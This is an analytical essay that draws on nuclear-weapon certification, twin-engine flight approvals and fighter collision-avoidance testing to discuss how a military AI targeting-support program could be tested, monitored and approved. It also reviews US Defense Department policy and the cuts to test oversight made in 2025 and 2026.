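The zero-failure rule requires about 3 million tests to support a limit of 1 in a million with 95% confidence, and about 3 billion to support a limit of 1 in a billion. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, so it could not have confirmed these limits by testing whole weapons.

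Engineers can make a one-in-a-million failure claim easier to test by dividing it between two barriers. If each barrier fails in at most 1 accident in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in at most 1 in a million. Each barrier then needs about 2,995 tests. But one accident can defeat several barriers. When a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the break-up triggered several of the steps that normally precede a detonation in one of its bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Designers therefore need physical reasons to expect that a fire or crash won't defeat both barriers at once.

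### Margin and uncertainty

Weapons must also work when a president orders their use, and here too the laboratories lack new explosive tests. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the laboratories began developing their present method, the *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, in 2001. Eardley (2005) and other members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed it. The method divides a weapon's operation into stages and defines a "gate" for each, which is the range within which some quantity must fall for the weapon to work.

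Let V be the best estimate of the quantity and T the best estimate of the threshold it must exceed. The margin M is V − T. The uncertainty U is the sum of how far the true value might lie below V and how far the true threshold might lie above T. The laboratories look at the ratio M/U.

A rocket igniter is a simpler example. Suppose it must release about 100 joules to light the motor, though the true threshold could be up to 10 joules higher. Engineers expect it to release 140 joules, but it could release up to 15 fewer. The margin is 40 joules and the combined uncertainty is 25 joules, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.6. Even in the worst credible case, the igniter releases 125 joules and the motor needs 110.

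The laboratories want the ratio to be well above 1, not just above it, because they may have underestimated the uncertainty.

### What the National Academies criticised

The QMU method helps the laboratories decide where to spend money and when to replace ageing parts. The US National Academies reviewed it for Congress in 2009. *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls the method sound and valuable and recommends that the laboratories use it more widely, but also identifies serious weaknesses.

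The laboratories had not agreed on whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two. If the two errors in the igniter example are independent and normally distributed, the igniter has a 1.3% chance of falling short when the 10 and 15 joules are one standard deviation each, and about a 1 in 220,000 chance when they are two. The ratio is 1.6 in both cases. Real distributions may have long tails, which would make failure more likely than either figure.

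The ratio can also fail to separate variation between devices from ignorance about all of them. The National Academies compare a stockpile in which 90% of devices work with one in which there is a 90% chance that they all work and a 10% chance that none does. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first stockpile but leaves it at 90% in the second. Copies of an AI model are more like the second stockpile. If version 3.1 of the video program has a fault that makes it mark a certain kind of ambulance as an army truck, every unit's copy has that fault, so running two copies doesn't help.

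Most of the laboratories' work on uncertainty examined how a code's output changed when its inputs changed. This missed errors in the code itself. The models omitted or crudely represented some physics, and even the best computers couldn't solve the equations finely enough. Users also sometimes adjusted a code's settings to fit selected old test results. The reviewers saw no clear way to estimate a code's accuracy for an experiment that nobody had done without relying heavily on expert judgement.

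### Annual assessment by rival laboratories

The margin method is only part of the evidence. According to the National Academies, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must tell the Secretary of Energy in writing every year whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. The supporting reviews also cover component tests and fault investigations, including the significance of faults still open, according to the same report. This keeps open faults under review, which did not happen with the Nimrod's "Open" hazards.

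The law requires each director to use a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives and compete for work. A Livermore scientist therefore has the knowledge and clearance to examine a Los Alamos warhead, and a professional incentive to find what its designers missed.

But the rivals aren't fully independent. The same agency funds them, they rely on the same archive of data from past explosions, and they may share mistaken assumptions about the physics.

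As parts age and engineers replace them, a warhead gradually becomes less like the version that was exploded in a test, so the directors have to decide each year whether the old evidence still applies. AI programmes face the same problem more severely.

### Why AI has less to extrapolate from

Reactor engineers can learn from a scale model a thirtieth of the size of the reactor because conservation of mass and energy holds at every scale. They can usually calculate which effects the model will exaggerate. Weapon scientists can check their codes against data from more than 1,000 explosions. Going beyond those data still takes a lot of judgement, as the National Academies point out, but the physics limits what can happen.

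No theory of learned systems is as trusted as reactor physics. Researchers can often predict how a language model's average error will fall as they train larger models on more data. But they can't use that average to predict which order a particular version will misread, or how an image classifier that works in one desert will perform in another. Changing a few pixels can make a classifier mistake a car for a truck. Reactors also undergo abrupt changes, such as boiling, but engineers can roughly predict when they will occur.

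Scaling arguments about steam also don't have to account for an enemy looking for weak points. If a team wants to extend a claim about a military AI system from deserts to towns, a scaling argument could therefore help it choose what to test in towns but couldn't replace the test.

For many AI systems, the prototype route in 50.43(e) is therefore a better model than the analysis route. The team would test the actual version in the actual conditions, with extra protection during the test. For example, analysts could use the video program at night for several months while the software blocks any mark from reaching a commander.

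### What a military AI programme can still borrow

A team can rank failure mechanisms without a theory of how neural networks generalise. The table ranks four possible problems with the video program.

| Failure mechanism | Possible harm | Present understanding | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts stop checking when marks arrive quickly | High | Poor | Test it first, with analysts and program together |
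| The program mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in dust | High | Moderate | Test the program alone on real dusty video |
| An unconfirmed mark gets past the gate | High | Good | Trace the code and run the 2,995 attempts |
| Vehicle icons differ slightly between screens | Low | Poor | Note it and move on |

The ranking depends on who does it, so the panel should include analysts as well as engineers. The ranking also can't include anything nobody has thought of, which is one reason to run combined tests as well as separate ones. Suppose the gate holds marks for a few seconds while it checks them, then releases them in batches. The gate passes its own test, and analysts do well in theirs, where marks arrive steadily. Only a test of the whole system would show that analysts miss errors when ten marks appear at once.

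The 50°F rule is also worth copying. Before a trial, the team could write down how large an error in its analysis would reopen the decision. For example, the limit could be a change of half a percentage point in the estimated miss rate. If the team later found that it had mislabelled some video, and correcting the labels moved the estimate by more than that, it would have 30 days to report the error and plan a new analysis.

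The NRC's tests at ROSA are a precedent for checks that the regulator pays for. A military test office with its own budget could replicate a trial even when the programme manager sees no need for it. The choice of facility also matters, because the NRC's tests at Oregon State used the same rig as Westinghouse and had the same distortions, whereas ROSA was larger and differed from both rigs Westinghouse had used.

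## How approvals widen, narrow or end as service experience grows

Aviation regulators can approve a limited use of an airliner engine first, then widen, narrow or end the approval as the service record grows, because every flight adds evidence of how the engine performs. The accident that an AP1000 reactor's emergency cooling is designed for may never happen, so years of normal running add little evidence that the cooling works.

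### Twin-engine flights over oceans

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it needs to land before the other fails. US rules keep such aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises more. By the 1980s new twins had the range to cross oceans, and airlines wanted to use it. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set conditions for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, which became known as ETOPS. To qualify, the combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, and the airline needed 12 months' experience with it. In 1988 the FAA added a 180-minute approval, normally open to airlines after a year at 120 minutes.

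The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned these policies into regulations, describes the engine-shutdown rate required for each approval level. The 1988 policy required about 0.05 shutdowns or fewer per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute approval, and 0.02 for 180-minute approval. The current design rule, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, adds a limit of 0.01 for longer approvals.

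Either engine on a twin-engine aircraft can fail first, so the rate of first failures per flight hour is twice the shutdown rate of one engine. The chance that the other engine then fails during the diversion is the shutdown rate multiplied by the diversion time. With 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a two-hour diversion, the first failure has a rate of 0.0001 per flight hour and the second has a probability of 0.0001, so both engines fail about once in 100 million flight hours. The 1985 circular set the same limit for unrelated failures.

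| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails on the way | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 | 1.1 |

The stricter shutdown rates reduce the risk more than the longer diversions increase it, because the risk depends on the square of the shutdown rate, as the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) explains. The table assumes that every first failure happens at the farthest point of the route, which overstates the danger, and that the two failures are independent.

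The required service record is long enough to tell good engines from mediocre ones. Engines with a true rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about five in 250,000 hours, while engines with a true rate of 0.05 would have 12 or 13 on average and only a 1.5% chance of five or fewer. The FAA also examines the cause of each shutdown and expects a fix.

The FAA keeps checking after it grants an approval. If the worldwide shutdown rate for a combination of aircraft and engine rises above its target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval. For 120-minute approvals, the target tightens to 0.02 once all airlines have made the required corrections, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. An airline can also lose its own authorisation. Under the 1985 circular, the local FAA office had to make sure that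 an airline with a worsening record fixed the problem promptly, or withdraw its permission for the long flights.

The number of these flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half.

### The Boeing 777's approval without a service record

Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day with passengers, when it would have no service record at all. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) replaced the missing record with five requirements:

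- Boeing had to design the propulsion system to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules required only that an aircraft could survive one.
- It had to find out what had caused shutdowns and diversions on its previous aircraft and keep those causes out of the 777.
- It had to put one engine of each type through 3,000 simulated flights, and fly one aircraft with each engine type on at least 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. On at least 500 of these flights, the aircraft had to carry a heavily used engine.
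- The failures in flight testing had to be similar in kind and frequency to those on twins that already had 180-minute approval.
- Boeing had to track and fix every problem that could affect long flights, and keep doing so for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

The FAA chose the figure of 3,000 flights because, on the aircraft it had already assessed, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within that many flights.

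Two commenters on the proposal opposed 180-minute approval without prior passenger service. One would have allowed 120 minutes at first, then 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for an engine derived from an older one or 50,000 for a new design. Another commenter objected that the required reliability was too high for any test programme to demonstrate statistically, and the FAA agreed. By the zero-failure rule, it takes about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to support a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours with 95% confidence. A thousand five-hour flights by a twin-engine aircraft would supply 10,000.

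The FAA therefore left the shutdown rate out of the 777's conditions and asked a board of its own specialists to judge each problem and its fix. It argued that random failures caused few shutdowns and that most came from design or manufacturing faults that thorough testing could have found. It also cited the Airbus A320, whose shutdown rate was 0.14 four months after entering service and took another year to reach 0.02. The A320 had only two shutdowns in its first two years, so the early rate looked bad mainly because the fleet had flown so few hours. An early rate that looks good is equally unreliable when it is based on so few hours.

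European regulators were more cautious than the FAA, which granted the full 180 minutes. Norris reported in Flight International, just before the 777 entered service in 1995, that the Europeans would grant no more than 120 minutes at first and wanted 50,000 engine-hours before they gave the version with General Electric engines 180 minutes. Passenger service later revealed a fault that the tests had missed. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its General Electric-powered 777s off transatlantic routes because of worn gearbox bearings.

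US rules now also offer a middle route, in which a manufacturer can combine 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of the early tests instead of completing the long programme of demonstration flights.

### A narrower approval for the 787

In April 2018 the FAA cut the diversion time limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140 (AIN, 2018). Several of these engines had failed over the previous year. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that Rolls-Royce had found compressor blades that vibrated at high thrust, at certain temperatures and altitudes, and could crack from fatigue. When one engine fails, pilots normally increase thrust on the other and may keep it high for hours. The diversion therefore made a second failure much more likely, contrary to the assumption that the engines fail independently.

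Millions of hours of ordinary flying would have provided little evidence about how an engine performs when it must power an aircraft alone for hours, because that rarely happens. The engineers' explanation of the blade failures was more informative than the shutdown rate. A military AI programme should likewise be able to narrow an approval on the basis of a well-supported engineering finding, without waiting for the error rate to rise.

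The FAA acted without asking for public comments and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. The 787s kept flying, but closer to airports. This was possible because the approval set a numerical limit on diversion length that the FAA could reduce, and because longer diversions were more dangerous.

AVweb's *FlyersRights* reports that a passenger group had criticised the original 330-minute approval, arguing that regulators traditionally waited for two years of trouble-free operation before approving more than two hours. The group was worried about the 787's batteries, so the engine trouble doesn't prove it right. Still, a slower approval would have exposed fewer long flights to the engine fault.

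### A fighter that pulls up by itself

Military research has also produced a narrow claim with a good service record. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. From the 1980s, the US Air Force, NASA and the F-16's manufacturer worked on an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

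The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. First, the system must not cause an accident, for example by acting on a bad position reading. Second, it must not interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose and would have pulled up in time. Avoiding collisions comes third, so the designers accepted that the system will miss some. Intervening earlier would prevent more crashes, but it would also spoil attack runs, and pilots would switch the system off. The third requirement is still essential, because a system that never acted would meet the first two.

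Engineers tested the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on a research F-16 through the 1990s, then on a production-standard aircraft in a programme that ended in 2010. The Air Force fielded it in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived at over 600 knots until the system pulled it out. By 2019 the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots.

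The claim stayed testable partly because it is limited to one aircraft, one kind of accident and one manoeuvre. It doesn't cover avoiding other aircraft or obstacles missing from the map. Each requirement also has its own recognisable failure. Pilots can judge whether an intervention was a nuisance, and flight data can show whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. Testers can safely repeat a dangerous dive by raising the ground in the system's map, so that even a late recovery happens well above the real ground.

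The saves are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but there are too few to establish how reliably. Even if it had never failed in service, seven successes would show only with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 35% of such emergencies. The evidence for its reliability still comes mostly from deliberate dives in testing.

### What survives a model update

Engineers wrote the rules that Auto GCAS follows and can trace what a change to one rule will affect. An AI update may replace the entire model, and the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models leaves little time to retest it. The claim about the video program expires with any new version, but the team doesn't have to discard all its evidence. For example, version 3.2 might have a retrained model but the same gate, screen and training course.

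| Evidence from version 3.1 | Value after the update |
|---|---|
| Attempts to force marks past the gate | Still counts, if the gate's code and its connection to the model are the same |
| The program's error rate on sealed video | Doesn't carry over, but helps the team choose the size of the next test |
| The analysts' miss rate | Carries over only if the new errors are as common and as easy to notice as the old ones |
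| Agreement between simulated and real flights | Needs a new check, since the new model may react differently to simulated dust |
| Correct labels for the test video | Still useful, if the developers haven't seen them |

The analysts' result is the easiest to misuse, because a better model may make fewer mistakes but those that remain may be harder to spot. If the model's errors halve and the analysts' miss rate triples, 50% more errors go undetected.

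The FAA said that the tests for later versions of the 777 would depend on how much a change had in common with the approved design. Engineers can't compare two neural networks the way they compare two turbine blades, because retraining can change nearly all of a model's internal numbers while barely altering its average score. A military team should therefore assume that a retrained model's errors differ from the old model's until a test shows otherwise.

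### Testing the old and new versions together

The easiest such test runs both versions on the same video. Suppose the team has 10,000 images of vehicles it knows are civilian. Version 3.1 wrongly marks 500 of them as military, and version 3.2 wrongly marks 450. If the team had used different images for each version, a gap of 50 could easily be luck. Using the same images lets the team examine the cases where the versions disagree. Say version 3.2 corrects 110 of the old errors and makes 60 new ones. If the versions were equally good, the 170 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 110 to 60 would happen less than once in 1,000 tests. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

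The method also reduces the number of images people need to label. If each version only decides whether an image contains a vehicle, the two are both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so people can compare them by checking only the images where they disagree. This doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the team still needs a random, fully labelled sample to estimate the new version's error rate.

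The team should examine the 60 new errors more closely than the total. If 40 of them involve ambulances, version 3.2 may be more dangerous even if it is more accurate on average. The team could follow Auto GCAS's order of priorities, requiring first that the update add no serious new kind of error, then that it not slow analysts down, and finally that it improve accuracy. The plan should name the groups that matter, such as ambulances and school buses, before anyone sees the disagreements.

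### Why a sealed test set wears out

Test video can lose its value even if the custodian keeps it secret, because every score gives the developers some information about it. Suppose they submit 20 versions of a program, each with a true rate of 5% for marking civilian vehicles as military, and the custodian tests them all on the same 2,000 vehicles. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 4.1% on average. A team that fields that version and reports its score will be claiming an improvement that doesn't exist. The effect is smaller when versions share many errors, because their scores are more similar. But if the developers use each score to decide what to change next, they can gradually fit the program to video they have never seen.

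Reusing a test set can do damage more slowly than this suggests. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the public ImageNet test set for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new one in 2019. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and Recht's team attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. The result is reassuring about comparisons between models, but less so about a claim that a model meets a fixed threshold, since even a careful copy of the old test gave very different scores.

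The custodian can keep the test useful for longer by reporting only a pass or a fail and limiting the number of attempts. The plan can also divide the allowed risk of a false pass among updates. If the team wants at most a 5% chance of any false pass over ten updates, each trial gets 0.5%, and the smallest possible trial of the analysts grows from 59 planted errors to 104. That calculation assumes that one trial's result doesn't help anyone prepare for the next, so each trial should use new errors.

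The DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to withhold their independent test data from developers. Under the manual, that dataset is also expected to grow over time. New data helps only if some of it replaces the old. If 90% of a test set has been in use for three years, a version of the system fitted to that 90% can still pass.

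### Monitoring for drift

A system can also get worse without an update through *drift*, a change in a model's operating conditions or input data. For example, a dry summer might bring more dust, or the enemy might start using civilian pickups. The manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. It also directs testers to support ways of returning a system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

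The team can track the brightness of the video, the share of vehicles the program marks and the share of marks analysts reject. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If analysts reject fewer marks, the program may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking.

Planted errors give a clearer signal. Suppose several units together review 10,000 marks a month, and the software plants 100 wrong ones among them. Under the plan, if analysts miss seven or more of the planted marks, the units go back from reviewing 30 marks an hour to 15, the narrower use that also passed the original trial.

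| Analysts' true miss rate | Chance that a month's results trigger the return |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 88% |

The rule would catch a large decline quickly and rarely raise a false alarm. But if the miss rate settled just above the 5% limit, several months might pass before the units slowed down. The team could use a lower trigger and accept more false alarms, since each one would slow the units for only a month.

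The narrower use also has to address the cause. The 787's shorter limit did so by reducing the time an engine spent at high thrust. But if the dust is too thick to see through, reviewing marks more slowly won't help analysts, and the units should switch the marks off in dust. Going back to version 3.1 might not help either, because its evidence also comes from before conditions changed. And a unit can narrow its use of the program only if its analysts still know how to do the rest of the work without it.

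### What a service record leaves out

An analyst who confirms a wrong mark may never find out, whereas a pilot knows when an engine has stopped. Suppose a unit has confirmed 2,000 marks, later learned what the vehicle really was in only 100 cases, and found four errors. The error rate among those 100 cases is 4%. Dividing the four errors by all 2,000 marks gives 0.2%, but that treats every unchecked mark as correct. The 4% may also be misleading, because units tend to investigate when someone complains. A better method is to choose confirmed marks at random each month and have people outside the unit establish what each vehicle was from other sources. Where they can't, as may happen after an attack in enemy territory, those cases should count as unknown instead of correct.

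Near misses go unrecorded too. If a commander notices at the last moment that the target is a bus and calls off the attack, no one has been hurt and there may be nothing to report. People also have reasons to keep quiet about an error they nearly made. Civil aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA since 1976, that gives people who report honest mistakes some protection from penalties. Such reports are good for finding new faults but poor for measuring how often faults occur, since a rise in reports may only mean that people have started to trust the system.

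Peacetime experience is weak evidence for a claim about war. Suppose a program has 5,000 checked marks without an error, but only 40 come from exercises with jamming and decoys. By the zero-failure rule, the whole record supports a claim that the error rate is at most 0.06% in the usual mix of conditions, but the 40 marks support a limit of only 7.2% under jamming and decoys. Friendly troops also played the enemy in those exercises, and they may have been less inventive than a real enemy. Patriot's crews in 2003 and the 737 MAX's pilots met combinations of events that earlier testing had not prepared them for.

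A programme could treat the start of a war as airlines treated their first year of ETOPS. It would begin with the narrowest approved use and widen it once random checks of wartime marks support the change. Commanders will want the widest use then. If they choose it, they should record that the evidence comes from peacetime.

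## What military AI programmes now require and do

US law and Pentagon policy already require much of the testing described so far, but they rarely set a number that a system has to reach. Since 2025, the Pentagon has also cut the office that checks the tests.

### The law on operational testing

Under the firmest requirement, set by Congress, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate production, the small first batch, until it has completed initial operational testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, must approve the test plan beforehand. The law also largely keeps the contractor's employees out of the tests and requires the head of DOT&E to tell Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

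This works better for tanks than for software. The Army can test 20 tanks and wait for the results before it orders 500. Software has no comparable production run, because copying it costs almost nothing. Congress has also created a separate route for buying software, and programmes that use it don't count as major programmes however much they cost. If the video program's developers took that route, every unit in the Army could receive the program without the law applying.

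### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must go through realistic developmental and operational testing. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks.

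Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, and that a monitoring regime is in place. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This resembles the expiry condition in a narrow claim, but someone still has to decide which changes are large enough, and they might treat a retrained model with the same mission and targets as a minor update.

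The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and that its design minimises failures. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It doesn't quantify either phrase, but it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, two reviewers could disagree about whether the same results were good enough.

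The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate section on testing. A weapon could therefore still have to be tested, on paper, without the senior officials checking that the testing was adequate. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, reproduces a legislative section that requires notification of these waivers.

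The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. A program that marks vehicles for analysts and leaves the attack to others probably falls outside it, although its mistakes could kill people. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the automation-bias experiments who was then a Pentagon policy official, as saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be widened to include any software that can select and engage targets by itself, because software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets increasingly makes the most important choice.

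### The manual for testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives operational testers more detailed instructions. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers build the model with a training set and tune it with a validation set. They share a test set with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers withhold the fourth set, the independent test dataset, which must contain no items from the other three. It must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. However, it may consist entirely of synthetic data, so a team could satisfy this rule without testing the model on any new real video.

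The manual also tells testers to help write the contracts so that they get access to the developer's training data, trained models and methods. If suppliers of commercial models agree, this access could let testers examine the models internally, which outside evaluators can seldom do.

Testers have to define criteria for an adequate test. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the conditions where the system will operate. These measures are useful, but the manual sets no minimum number of tests, confidence level or pass mark. A team could comply with 20 planted errors or with 286. If analysts caught all 20, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that they miss at most 14% of wrong marks.

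Testers must also evaluate whether operators can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions, and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Testing the last of these is close to measuring the miss rate, but the manual doesn't require the rate itself or specify how common errors should be in a trial. Each programme also decides what triggers new tests after fielding.

The manual's biggest gap is that it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as in the video program. The DoD intends to update it when test procedures for the other methods mature. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to help commanders with battle management and targeting, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting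 Military Targets*. Such agents usually run on generative models. Other rules may still require testing, but the Pentagon's most detailed test instructions don't cover these agents.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest public text. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate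 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The agencies will publish these methods only "where appropriate", so they may exist without being public. The 2024 manual also appears to have no public replacement, although GAO reports that a November 2025 memo from the defense secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its test requirements.

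The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would make validated claims easier to maintain. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

The role of the human may be changing. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and did not publish it. The new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If this change comes, teams will have to test their operators again, because an analyst who only monitors has to notice a mistake and intervene in time to prevent an attack, while one who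 must confirm each mark can prevent it by doing nothing.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and it now oversees fewer programmes. The directive's testing requirements still apply to a weapon that comes off the oversight list, but DOT&E no longer has to approve the test plan, so approval falls to the service that wants the weapon.

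The law still requires DOT&E to approve the operational test plans of every major programme. With fewer staff, the office has less capacity to question a sample size or send someone to watch a trial, though it could still do the job well if the lost posts duplicated work done elsewhere.

In July 2026 the Pentagon also removed the office's reports from public view. Outsiders had relied on them for years to learn about faults that programme offices had little reason to publicise, such as the poor training of Patriot crews. Congress can still receive reports and cleared officials can still read them, but independent researchers have lost one of their few ways to compare the Pentagon's claims about a system with its own testers' findings.

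The Pentagon office that promotes responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

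### GAO's review of ten projects

These figures come from a review by GAO. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives some of the answers:

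- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which include testing and real-time monitoring.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The six teams that found risks may be doing better than the others, since a team that reports no risk may not have looked for any. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a team that can't tell whether a system has got worse has no basis for narrowing its use. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The sample is also so small that, even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

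The GAO director who led the review pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules. The survey also covered what teams had done, not how well their systems worked. A project could follow every tenet and still produce a system with a high error rate.

### Maven and Project Convergence

The public can learn little about the error rates of military AI, even for Maven, the best-known system. Its last public accuracy figures are from 2024. Its accuracy averaged 60% but reportedly fell below 30% in snow, so a commander in a cold country would have needed to know more than the average.

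In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Newer classified results may be much better, but there is still no public figure for how often analysts miss Maven's mistakes.

The Army has continued Project Convergence, a series of large experiments in which soldiers try out new technology from many suppliers together, and held the latest trials in July 2026. At the first, in 2020, it reported cutting the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That result didn't show how often the faster process would pick the wrong target. Experiments like these are good at revealing which systems can't exchange data and which tools soldiers ignore. To validate a claim about a system, the Army would have to fix the version being tested and set a pass mark before the event.

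### The argument about speed

The Pentagon argues for moving fast because harm happens while a useful system waits for approval. A base without a working defence against drones is already in danger, and the September 2026 counter-drone memo tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. In January, when the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that prioritises speed, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The strategy created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, which could include much of the directive and the manual.

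Cautious development has been slow. GAO found that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes, during which an enemy can change its equipment and tactics many times.

Fielding a system also teaches things that a test range can't, because a real opponent has more reason to defeat it than a practice one. CSIS describes how Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew as soldiers asked for more. Russia is already fielding fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. CSIS concludes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth complained that war was changing faster than the process to support it when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on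 30 September. The command is due to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, cover its commander, career fields and legal authority, but not testing.

A critic can accept nearly all of this and reply that people learn from fielding a system only if they find out about its mistakes. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being good and saving ten lives a month, and a 10% chance of being faulty and causing ten deaths a month. A month-long trial that reliably detects the fault also delays the benefits, so an average of nine lives are not saved. Without the trial, the fault causes an average of one death for every month that it goes unnoticed. Fielding the system at once is therefore better only if people would notice the fault within nine months.

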